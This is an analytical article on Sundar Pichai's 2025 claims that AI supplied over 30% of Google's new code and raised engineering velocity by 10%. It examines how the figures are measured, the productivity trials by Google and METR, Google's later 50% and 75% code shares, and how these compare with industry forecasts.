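# Sundar Pichai's 2025 figures for AI coding at Google: 30% of code and a 10% gain in engineering velocity

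## What did Pichai say about AI and coding at Google in 2025?

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, gave two public figures in 2025 for AI's effect on programming at Google. In April he told investors that well over 30% of the code entering the company's systems involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted. In June, on a podcast, he estimated that AI had raised "engineering velocity" by 10%, a figure he considered more important than the first. He used the term to mean how much engineering work the whole company gets done in a given time.

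Before running Google, Pichai helped create its Chrome web browser, which he discusses at length in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, the interview in which he gave the 10% figure. Google's workforce is large enough that a small percentage gain amounts to a lot of labour. Alphabet ended 2024 with about 183,000 employees, according to CRN's *Google Q4 2024 Earnings* (2025). Pichai gave the number of engineers only as "tens of thousands", but Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, analysed the work of about 54,000 of its developers during 2024 in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*.

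### How AI-written code gets into Google's software

The simplest AI help for writing code is code completion. As an engineer types, a model suggests the next few words or lines, which the engineer can accept with a keystroke. Tabachnyk and colleagues, who built this feature at Google, report that in March 2025 engineers accepted 45% of the suggestions that counted as seen, and that each accepted suggestion added an average of 62 characters, or roughly one line of code. Google's engineers can also select a passage and type a short instruction, such as "add tests" or "fix", and the model proposes an edited version.

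A coding agent does much more on its own. Given a bug report, it might search for the relevant files, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again before handing the result to a person. In June 2024 this was still mostly a prospect at Google. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that automation of whole tasks, from diagnosing a problem to getting a fix into the code, had begun to show "initial evidence of feasibility".

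An engineer's changes go through code review before they join the shared codebase, whether or not AI wrote the code. The engineer bundles the edits into one self-contained package (a "change list" at Google, a "pull request" at many other companies), a colleague reads it and asks for corrections, and the package goes in once the reviewer approves. AI adds an earlier check, because the engineer also has to judge each suggestion before accepting it. Chandra and Tabachnyk observed that the author of the code "increasingly becomes a reviewer", and that the time spent on this checking reduces the time the suggestion saves.

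### From "more than a quarter" to "well over 30%"

The April 2025 figure updated one from the previous autumn. On October 29, 2024, in prepared remarks to investors on Alphabet's quarterly earnings call, Pichai said that AI was generating "more than a quarter of all new code at Google", which was "then reviewed and accepted by engineers" (*2024 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2024). He said this helped engineers "do more and move faster", but did not say how much faster.

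Much of the coverage focused on the percentage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, a newsletter about the software industry, found the part about review more telling, because Google already tests its software with heavy automation and still let no AI-generated code reach its products without a human reading it. The headline of McKenna (2024), *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, omits the word "new". Pichai had spoken of new code, as McKenna's article does, but the headline seems to cover all the code Google has written and still runs. A company could get a quarter of this month's code from AI and still have very little AI-written code in its systems overall.

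Pichai gave the next figure on April 24, 2025, in an unscripted answer on Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025). Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, had asked where Google was using generative AI most internally and whether it was ready to supplement or augment the workforce. Pichai recalled his earlier number as "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" and then said, "That number is well over 30% now." Code that is "checked in" has passed review and joined the shared code, so he was still talking about new code. The remarks that Pichai (2025) published on Google's blog the same day don't include the figure because they cover only the prepared part of the call.

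Pichai's October and April figures probably both measure the percentage of new code that came from AI output an engineer accepted. He presented them as the same statistic, and Google's tool builders count accepted characters. His wording did change, from code "generated" by AI in October to code that "involves" accepted suggestions in April. Read strictly, the April wording could cover a hundred-line change in which the engineer accepted a single AI line, which would make the 30% a much weaker claim. But his April answer began "I think, the last time I said a number", so the exact verb is weak evidence that he meant a different measure.

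He quickly moved on from the number to say that, "more importantly", Google was working on "early agentic workflows", meaning coding agents, with its newer models.

### How a share of code became a share of employees

Some trade outlets reported the April figure as a share of people rather than code. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported that "the number of employees accepting AI-suggested code has exceeded 30 percent". CIOTech Outlook's *Google Accelerates AI Adoption with 30% of Code Written Using AI* (2025) refers to code in its headline, but its text reports that about a third of developers use AI recommendations. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) stayed closer to the original by citing nearly one in three code changes, though it also wrote "all code" where Pichai had meant new code.

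The share of code that comes from AI can be very different from the share of engineers who use AI. If every engineer at a company accepted AI suggestions for 30% of their code, AI would account for 30% of the code, and 100% of the engineers would be using it. Google in 2025 was probably closer to that case than to the one CRN described. Of the 54,000 developers whom Tabachnyk and colleagues studied, about 36,000, or two-thirds, had adopted the edit-by-instruction feature by December 2024, even though engineers have to invoke it themselves. Code completion appears automatically as they type, so presumably even more of them used it.

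Most of Google's developers were already using AI when the company's gain was estimated at 10%, so further gains would have to come mainly from better tools or heavier use of them. Someone who mistakenly believed that only a third of the developers used AI would instead expect large further gains once the other two-thirds joined in.

CIOTech Outlook and Digital Watch both make a smaller error, reporting that customer service teams led the adoption of AI-assisted coding. When Pichai mentioned those teams, he had moved on from coding to AI use across the whole company, and his next example was the finance team preparing for the earnings call.

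### The podcast exchange

The 10% figure comes from episode 471 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, published on June 5, 2025. Before asking about productivity, Fridman said that many programmers were "really worried that they will lose their jobs", and asked how worried they should be and how they should adapt.

Pichai said on the podcast that "around 30%" of code now used AI-generated suggestions "or whatever it is". The drop from "well over 30%" six weeks earlier is almost certainly loose speech. He said "the most important metric" was how much AI had increased engineering velocity across the company. He called this hard to measure, said that Google tried to measure it rigorously, and put the current estimate at 10%, but did not explain how Google arrives at the number.

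Pichai immediately added that "we plan to hire more engineers next year", because "the opportunity space of what we can do is expanding too". A 10% gain lets a company do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people, depending on whether it has enough worthwhile work to do. Pichai thinks Google does. Later in the conversation, he said that an engineer who magically became twice as productive would create more things.

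Alphabet's other statements partly fit the hiring plan. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, repeatedly told investors in 2025 to expect some growth in headcount. But when an analyst asked her about cost savings in February, in Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* (2025), she said that moderating headcount growth would be important, and in the same answer she listed writing code with AI among the company's efficiencies. So investors heard about AI coding as part of an effort to keep costs down, even though the message to programmers was that AI would come with more hiring. Both can be true if Google hires more engineers but fewer than it otherwise would have. Pichai gave no number for the plan and limited his optimism to "the near to midterm", so it offers little reassurance to a programmer thinking about a whole career.

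In the rest of his answer, Pichai said he hoped AI would take over drudgery, leave engineers more time for design and problem-solving, and let more people create software. He pointed out that more people play chess now than ever. The analogy is a weak answer to a question about jobs, since hardly anyone plays chess for a living.

Fridman replied, "I think I'm like 5x more productive", and said he expected productivity to rise further very soon, even on a code base as large as Google's. A fivefold improvement is a gain of 400%, forty times what Pichai had just reported. The two figures barely conflict, because they measure very different things. Fridman was giving his own impression of his side projects, where one person picks the tasks and doesn't have to work with anyone else's code. Pichai's estimate is an average over tens of thousands of people, including many who do little work that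 AI could speed up. Fridman also acknowledged that programmers who generate a lot of code with AI don't use all of it, and that a lot of editing remains.

Pichai did not dispute the fivefold figure. He said "the big unlock" would come when agents became much more robust, and then defended his own number: "I think the 10% is a massive number." He said it would be phenomenal if someone found a way to make a large organisation with tens of thousands of engineers 10% more productive. If we crudely assume that output grows in step with headcount, a 10% gain across the 54,000 developers in Google's study is worth about 5,400 additional engineers. That supports his point, although the gain for each developer is modest, about half a day's extra work in a five-day week.

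Pichai also distinguished the 10% productivity gain from statistics of the form "this percentage of code is now written by AI", and said the gain was the more important of the two. He had been giving investors such statistics since October, so he was in effect telling listeners not to read too much into his own earlier 30% figure. This makes the 10% somewhat more credible, because an executive whose company sells AI coding tools has good reason to lead with the larger figure, and he volunteered the smaller one. It is still a company's estimate of the benefit from its own products.

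When Fridman brought up tools that can work across an entire code base, Pichai mentioned using them for migrations, which move software from one system or version to another, and for refactoring old code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. He still recommended studying computer science to anyone with a passion for the subject. Google planned to bring back at least one in-person round in its job interviews to make sure candidates knew the fundamentals.

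### July 2025: no new number

On July 23, 2025, during Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025), Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak reminded Pichai that he had given figures for internal efficiency in the past and asked whether there was anything new. Pichai neither repeated nor revised the 30% or the 10%. Instead, he said Google was "now beginning to roll out agentic coding journeys for our software engineers", and that use had picked up particularly in the last few weeks, after months in which the same tools had "a lot of friction points". He also described agents in general as slow, costly and sometimes brittle, and said he expected people to use them more broadly in 2026.

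In April, Pichai said Google's coding agents were "early", and in June he described them as the next big gain. In late July, Google was only starting to give them to its engineers at large. The 10% estimate from June therefore mostly reflects code completion and other tools that help with a line or a passage at a time. It is a poor guide to what agents did for Google afterwards, when the AI share of code rose as high as 75%, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

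## What do the 30% and the 10% measure, and how can both be true?

The 30% measures how much of the text of new code comes from AI, and the 10% measures how much more work engineers get done. Both can be true because engineers spend much of their time on things other than typing, so AI can supply a lot of the text and still speed up the work only a little. Google has published a formula for counting AI-written characters, but not the method behind the 10%.

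### How Google counts AI-written code

In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk defined the AI share of code as the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the total of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand. They excluded pasted text. The share by this measure was 50%.

Engineers paste a lot of code, for example when they move a function to another file or copy an old test to start a new one. Tabachnyk and colleagues later published AI's share for four weeks in March 2025, calculated with and without pastes in the denominator. The share was 28.7% with pastes (except whole files and anything of 1,000 characters or more) and 70.6% without them.

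The two percentages imply that, out of every 100 characters counted, about 29 came from accepted AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Without the pasted characters, AI supplied 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. So in the spring of 2025 a Google executive could have truthfully said that AI wrote either 29% or 71% of the company's new code. The 71% figure is a fair measure of how much typing AI has replaced. The 29% figure is closer to what most people would understand by "new code", but it is still imprecise, because much of the pasted text is presumably old code in a new place, and some of it may have come from an AI chat window.

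Pichai did not say which count he used, but it was probably the one that includes pastes. That count gives 28.7% for March, close to the "well over 30%" he gave in April, and Google's other AI editing tools could account for the difference. Switching to that count would also explain why the share seemed to drop from 50% in June 2024 to "more than a quarter" that October, while the tools were improving. If pastes made up 59% of characters in 2024 as well, including them would reduce the 50% to about 20%.

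Whichever denominator Google uses, accepted characters are a rough measure of AI's contribution. An engineer who accepts ten lines and then rewrites eight of them has still added ten lines to the AI total. The share can also rise without the model getting better at programming. Tabachnyk and colleagues increased it by 41% (in relative terms) with a caching system, which reuses the model's earlier predictions so that suggestions keep up with a fast typist. Engineers are unlikely to have got 41% more done as a result.

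The same researchers call the share a "proxy" for productivity and write that real changes in productivity are harder to measure. In 2022, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* had already described the effect on productivity, beyond accepted suggestions and engineers' own impressions, as an open question. According to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, by October 2026 Pichai no longer considered the percentage of AI-written code relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

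### What the 10% counts

A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company measures the gain as the extra engineering capacity AI tools create, in hours per week. So the 10% is a claim about time, not directly about the volume of code.

Google has not said whether the 10% means time saved or extra output, though the difference hardly matters at this size. An engineer who saves 4 hours in a 40-hour week has freed 10% of the week, but can now do 40 hours' worth of work in 36, which is an 11% gain in output. A 10% gain in output requires saving only about 3.6 hours.

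Google has not published how it converts records of tool use into hours saved. It does have detailed logs. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe company metrics for the number of changes each developer submits per month, the active coding time behind each change, and the time developers spend looking things up outside the editor. It is unknown whether the 10% figure draws on any of these.

Pichai also didn't say what baseline the 10% is measured against. Google's engineers already had an early form of AI code completion in 2022, so a 10% gain over working without AI would be a smaller achievement than a 10% gain over the previous year's tools. His phrasing ("using AI") suggests the comparison is with no AI. He didn't give an error range either. If the true gain could easily be 2% or 18%, the estimate would support much weaker conclusions than if it were accurate to within a percentage point.

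Finally, Google hasn't explained whether it counts only the time an engineer no longer spends writing code, or also subtracts the time that engineer and others spend checking and fixing what the AI wrote. For a gain as small as 10%, this choice can change the result a lot.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that writing code takes up 30% of an engineer's time and that AI saves 30% of that. The saving is 30% of 30%, or 9% of all working time. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 91, so output per hour rises by a factor of 1/0.91, or about 10%. In general, if *w* is the share of time spent writing code and *s* is the share of that time AI saves, then

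gain in output = 1 / (1 − *w* × *s*) − 1.

Both 30% figures here are assumptions, and neither is Pichai's 30%. An engineer who accepts AI text for 30% of the code might save much less than 30% of the writing time, because checking the text also takes time. The saving could also be larger than 30% if the AI supplies parts the engineer would have had to look up.

The table applies the formula to a 40-hour week, with a deduction for extra checking in the second row.

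| Illustrative case | Net hours saved per week | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code takes 12 hours; AI saves 30% of them | 3.6 | 10% |
| The same, with 1.2 more hours spent checking AI output | 2.4 | 6% |
| Writing code takes 20 hours; AI saves 30% of them | 6.0 | 18% |
| Writing code takes 12 hours; AI saves all of them | 12.0 | 43% |

In the last row, AI writes all of the code instantly, but the speedup is still only 1/0.7, a gain of about 43%. The engineer still spends 28 hours on design, debugging, meetings and reading other people's code. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, which programmers normally apply to computers. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. To get past 43%, AI would also have to shorten the other 28 hours.

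The second row shows how much the treatment of review matters. The extra checking takes less than 15 minutes a day, which an engineer might not notice, but it removes more than a third of the gain.

### Google's own trial

The best evidence on whether AI saved Google's engineers time comes from a randomized controlled trial. Such a trial assigns people or tasks at random to work with or without AI, so that the difference in results can be credited to AI. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 96 full-time software engineers at Google in June and July 2024. Each engineer received the same ten files, with 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and had to add a service that logged messages from a made-up product. The task was finished when all the tests passed. Half the engineers could use three AI tools: code completion, a tool that adapts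 pasted code to its new surroundings, and the edit-by-instruction tool.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without took 114. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if AI had no effect. After adjusting for seniority and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 40% less time to 3% more. So the trial is decent evidence that the tools helped on this task, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how much.

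The 21% time saving in the trial is compatible with a company-wide gain of 10%. If engineers spent 45% of their week on work like the trial task and saved 21% of that time, their output would rise by about 10%. Nobody measured the 45%, but it's plausible, since 36% of the participants reported spending five or more hours a day on coding activities and the rest reported four or fewer.

Paradis and colleagues cautioned that the effect might not carry over to other work, and acknowledged the risk in evaluating their own company's tools. They also didn't study code quality, so an engineer who quickly wrote code that passed the tests but was hard to maintain would have counted as a pure gain.

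### A trial that found a slowdown

A month after Pichai gave the 10% figure, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a trial with the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

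Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Screen recordings help explain where the time went. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning them up. In the terms of the worked example, checking and rework took more time than the AI saved.

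Familiarity with the code probably explains much of the contrast with Google's trial. Google's engineers were working in code they had never seen, where an AI that can read it quickly is obviously useful. METR's developers knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Google employs people in both situations. Its codebase is large and old, like the projects in METR's trial, but its engineers also regularly have to change code that someone else wrote. A company-wide average gain of 10% could therefore include many engineers whom AI slowed down.

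Engineers may keep using AI even where it slows them down. METR's developers were free not to use it on the tasks where the researchers allowed it, but they mostly kept using it because they thought it was helping. METR (2025) later described people's poor estimates of their own speedup as a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. That seems right, since the slowdown comes from 16 people in an unusual setting. Google's 10% would also be much less reliable if it were based on engineers' own estimates of hours saved.

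### Newer tools, and a trial that stopped working

Both trials tested early tools. Google's engineers used the company's tools from the summer of 2024, and METR's developers used models available between February and June 2025. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable AI could speed up developers even in METR's setting.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were becoming common. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that those ten now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, neither result rules out AI having no effect on task time.

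METR does not take them at face value, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. In addition, developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

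METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models bring "material acceleration" and that this trial design had become unreliable. The intervals alone don't fully support the first conclusion, which also rests on METR's interviews with developers and the direction of the bias. These are reasonable grounds for believing in a speedup, but they don't establish its size.

### From one task to a whole company

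Even a perfect trial of one task would not measure the company-wide gain, because a large speedup on rare work adds little to the total. Google later reported doing one code migration six times as fast. If migrations took up 2% of engineering time, doing all of them that fast would raise the company's output by less than 2%.

Code also has to be reviewed by other people before it ships. If engineers start writing 110 changes a day but their colleagues can review only 100, the company still ships 100, and the other 10 wait. Data from the engineering-analytics company Faros AI suggest that something like this has happened elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that among the 22,000 developers in Faros's records in May 2026, individuals were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown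 several times faster than output. These are percentages of different things, so the larger increases don't necessarily outweigh the gain in output. If an engineer spends two hours a week on review and that time grows by half, she loses one hour, which is less than the 3.6 hours saved in the worked example. But a measure that counted only the hours saved would leave out the hour lost.

A company can also gain more than task timings suggest. An engineer might start a second task while an agent works on the first, or fix small problems that weren't worth the effort before. A trial that times one task at a time wouldn't measure either benefit.

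Tabachnyk and colleagues followed Google's developers in their ordinary work from November 2023 to December 2024. They compared how output changed over time for the two-thirds who adopted the edit-by-instruction tool during 2024 and the third who did not. Adopters submitted 17.5% more code changes per month than they otherwise would have (confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%). If the two groups started from similar levels, that averages out to about 12% across all 54,000 developers, which is close to Pichai's 10%.

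The match is suggestive, but there are two reasons in the study itself not to rely on it. First, the developers chose when to adopt the tool, and may have done so just as they entered a stretch of heavy coding. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule this out, and the effect was largest in the first two months, as one would expect if this were part of the explanation. Second, the active coding time behind each change did not drop significantly, although it should have fallen if the tool worked mainly by making each change quicker to write.

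## What has Google reported since?

Google has reported a much higher AI share of code since June 2025, but it does not appear to have published a new company-wide figure for engineering velocity. The share reached 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. In October 2026 Pichai said the percentage was no longer relevant. That month Google published an assessment that found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole.

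### From 50% to 75%

Pichai said in a statement on April 22, 2026 that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve what the AI wrote. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) quotes Pichai calling the work "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents. Nine months earlier, he had told investors that Google was only beginning to give its engineers such tools.

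| Date | AI share | What Google's figure covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| April 2025 | Well over 30% | Checked-in code that involved accepted AI suggestions |
| Fall 2025 | 50% | New code that AI generated |
| April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |

These percentages don't show how much code Google produced. If the total stayed the same from October 2024 to April 2026, AI replaced two thirds of the code engineers had been writing themselves. If engineers wrote as much themselves as before, the total tripled, leaving people with much more code to review and maintain. The effect on velocity could be very different in the two cases.

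Google's share was high in 2026 but not unique. Semafor reports that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reached 65% the same month and that Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by midyear. Snap immediately cut its planned headcount, whereas Pichai had paired his 2025 figures with a plan to hire more engineers. For the wider industry, EconoTimes cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That is a looser category than Google's.

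### Do the 2025 and 2026 shares count the same thing?

Approving a coding agent's work is probably not quite the same as accepting code completions. Engineers accept completions a line or so at a time, but they may not see an agent's code until the whole change is finished. An engineer who approves three hundred lines at once has probably thought less about each line than one who accepts three hundred suggestions.

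Agents may also change how copied code is counted. Pasted text made up about 59% of the characters in Google's data for March 2025. Text counts as pasted when an engineer copies an old test to start a new one, but presumably counts as AI-generated when an agent does the same thing. If agents had done all of that pasting, the AI share would have been 88% instead of 29%, even though engineers would have typed just as much. Part of the climb to 75% could therefore come from agents taking over copying that engineers used to do with a couple of keystrokes. Google hasn't published its method for counting agents' output, so the size of this effect is unknown.

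Google probably didn't switch to the count that leaves out pasted text. By that count the share was already 71% in March 2025, so 50% the following fall would have been a steep drop while the tools were improving and spreading.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) relays newer coding statistics from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to the article, AI's share of production code is over 75%, and the percentage of code changes with "nearly 75% AI involvement" rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September. The quoted phrase is unclear, but it most naturally refers to changes in which AI wrote about three-quarters of the code or more.

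The 44% is a share of changes, so a one-line fix counts as much as a thousand-line feature. It is consistent with Pichai's figure of 75% for April. For example, if all the changes were the same size, and AI wrote 95% of the code in the mostly-AI changes and 59% of the code in the rest, it would have written about 75% of the total.

According to the same article, around 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If the 91% and 88% figures cover the same set of changes, at least 79% of those changes were both mostly written by AI and repeatedly guided or edited by a person. An engineer can therefore write very little of a change and still spend a lot of time on it. The 88% figure is more useful than the 91% for estimating how much labour AI saves, although it doesn't measure how long the guidance took.

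So at most about 12% of changes went through without that kind of repeated help. They were probably easier than average, since engineers have good reason to give agents the simplest work first. Any large gain in velocity would have to come mostly from agents speeding up the other 88%, even with a person still involved.

### The migration done six times faster

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* also reports the one example of a speedup that Pichai gave along with the 75% figure. He said agents and developers working together had completed a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Google's engineers already had AI code completion in early 2025, so if the figure is right, the improvement over working without AI could be even larger.

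Semafor cautions that claims like this are "pretty impossible to fact-check". "Six times faster" could refer to engineers' hours or to calendar time, which can differ a lot. An agent that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, against an engineer's 40, so it would finish in less than a quarter of the calendar time even if it worked no faster than a person. Pichai values this about agents. He said on a podcast in October 2026 that they run in the cloud around the clock and can pick up where a person left off, as relayed in IT之家's *谷歌CEO皮查伊：AI智能体的优势，是每周7天、每天24小时不间断工作* (2026).

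Even if the sixfold figure refers to engineers' hours, one project can't establish a company average, and Pichai presumably chose this one because it went well. Migrations also suit agents unusually well. Much of the work is making similar edits in many places, and existing tests can show whether the software still behaves as it did, whereas no such test exists for deciding what a new product should do.

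Sixfold faster migrations alone would raise the whole company's output by 10% only if migrations had previously taken up about 11% of all engineering time, and would double it only if they had taken up 60%. A company with so much old code could conceivably spend 11% of its engineering time on migrations, but not 60%.

### Pichai moves on from the percentage

In October 2026 Pichai said that the percentage of code written by AI was no longer a relevant measure at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality, as Fraga reported on October 22. A day later, Hindustan Times published *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* (2026). "Influences" is much weaker than "generated". An engineer who asks an AI one question and then writes the whole change by hand has arguably been influenced by AI, so "almost all" should not be read as the next figure in the series after 75%.

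He has a good argument for dropping the percentage. When AI wrote a quarter of the code, a rise in the share showed that engineers were finding more uses for it. Once nearly every change involves AI, the percentage can't rise much further, and it doesn't show whether agents save engineers time or waste it. Adding quality to the list also makes sense, because hours saved would count quickly written code as a gain even if it broke a month later.

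Emphasizing productivity over the AI share of code is also convenient for Google, because the share was the one figure about its internal use of AI that outsiders could follow from year to year. Pichai pointed to productivity in 2026, as he had in 2025, but this time Google does not seem to have given a company-wide number for it.

Velocity has probably risen by more than 10% since Pichai made that estimate, because agents were barely in use at Google then and they can do more than write code. In the worked example, automating all 12 hours of writing code in a 40-hour week raised output by 43%. If an agent also runs the tests and fixes errors, saving the engineer another 4 hours, the gain is 67%. But if supervising the agent and reviewing its work takes 4 extra hours, the gain falls back to 43%.

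Supervision and review seem to have become a larger part of the job. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes a team of people and agents working together. Writing software became "incredibly fast", and the bottleneck moved to reviewing and integrating the new code. One team's experience is thin evidence about all of Google, but this account is probably more candid than an earnings call would be. IT之家 mentions an engineering director at Cisco, the network equipment maker, who manages more than ten agents. Supervising them means constantly switching between tasks, and the director's working day has become more intense but no shorter.

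### Google's assessment of AI research

Google's AI researchers are a small part of its engineering workforce, but speeding up their work could matter more than speeding up other engineering, because their work produces the next AI model. If that model speeds up the research further, progress could compound. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses this possibility in its chapter on loss of control. The worry is that AI research could move too fast for people to notice and correct problems in the systems it produces.

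The report's two main findings on the subject are that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of AI R&D "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". "End-to-end" here means the whole process of producing a better model, from choosing an idea and writing the code to running experiments, training the model and checking the results.

The two findings are compatible for the same reason that a 30% share of code is compatible with a 10% gain in velocity. Unlike most software engineers, AI researchers also often have to wait for large training runs, and an agent that writes the code for an experiment in five minutes doesn't make the experiment run any faster. Computing power is scarce enough at Google that, according to IT之家, Pichai uses agents to monitor how product areas use it, while he and other managers still make the major decisions about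 who gets it.

A finding of "no significant acceleration" is good evidence against AI having doubled the pace of research at Google, but weak evidence against a gain of 5% or 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that engineering makes up half the time it takes to develop a model and that the project lasts a year. A 10% gain in engineering velocity would shorten the project by a little over two weeks. Projects vary by more than that anyway, so an assessment of the whole process could easily miss it. If engineering became twice as fast, the project would finish three months early, which would be much harder to overlook.

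Timing also limits the finding, because a model released in October 2026 results partly from decisions and experiments made many months earlier, when Google's agents were less capable and fewer changes were mostly AI-written. Any speedup from the agents of September 2026 would show up mainly in later models.

Acceleration might also show up in the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines results from many tests into a single capability score. The best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared in September 2024. For models without that ability, the rate was 6 points a year. If AI tools were making research faster and faster, one might expect the line to curve upward.

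But AI may be contributing even if the line is straight. Further improvements may be getting harder to find, in which case progress would have slowed without AI's help. A steeper line could also come from companies spending far more on computing power. Alphabet alone planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International. To separate these causes, Google would need to know how quickly its researchers would have worked without AI, which it can't observe.

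### Kavukcuoglu credits AI for faster releases

About six weeks after Argon's release, Google executive Koray Kavukcuoglu seemed to say nearly the opposite. He is Google's chief AI architect and has taken over Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. In an interview published on November 29, 2026, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and said it had contributed to faster releases, The News International reports.

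"Recursive self-improvement" often means that AI systems build better AI systems largely on their own, each generation speeding up the next. The News International describes Kavukcuoglu's version more modestly, as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. That is compatible with Google's finding that AI has automated some components of the work. It also fits Pichai's statement in October, reported by Hindustan Times, that Google's researchers had used agents to develop new models, but that human involvement remained crucial and fully self-improving AI was still distant.

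The disagreement is over how much AI's help matters. Kavukcuoglu called it a major factor, while Google's report found no significant acceleration overall. Both could be right, most likely because they applied different standards. Help that a lab's leader would call major, such as cutting weeks of debugging to days, might still barely change the time between generations of models. Alternatively, AI might now be improving research faster than it was when Google did the assessment, but two months is a short time for such a change.

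The release schedule doesn't settle the question. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in the 36 days between October 13 and November 18, 2026. That is too short for Google to have made much use of each model in developing the next, so it had probably developed several in parallel. A company can also release models more often by splitting one research effort into several products, or by spending less time on each before launch.

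Google's incentives also differ between these statements. An executive competing for customers and investors benefits from saying that AI is speeding up the lab's work, while a safety report with the same finding would invite demands for stricter safeguards. The report deserves more weight on the size of the effect, because it addresses the whole research process and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much time AI had saved.

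## How do the figures compare with forecasts of rapid coding automation?

In the spring of 2025, several technology executives and researchers made forecasts that sounded far more dramatic than Pichai's figures. Some predicted the share of the world's code that AI would write, which can be compared with Google's 30%. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, which is closer to Google's 10% gain in engineering velocity. The boldest prediction about code failed to come true by its deadline almost everywhere. So far, the prediction about research looks too high for Google. It looks roughly right for Anthropic, but that is based on an estimate that outsiders can't check.

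### Predictions about the AI share of code

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He did not limit the forecast to Anthropic. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it, so he wasn't predicting that AI would do 90% of their work.

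Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the company's LlamaCon event on April 29 that he was betting that AI would do maybe half of development within a year. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, predicted on the 20VC podcast that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, but that people would still be responsible for the design.

| Forecast | Deadline | Google | Forecaster's own company | Industry (Sonar survey) |
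|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% of code | June to September 2025 | 50% in fall 2025 | Anthropic: 70% to 90% in January 2026 | 42% for 2025 |
| Amodei: essentially all code | March 2026 | 75% in April 2026 | As above, two months before the deadline | 55% expected for 2026 |
| Zuckerberg: half of development | April 2026 | 75% of code in April 2026 | Meta: aiming for about Google's level by mid-2026 | 55% expected for 2026 |
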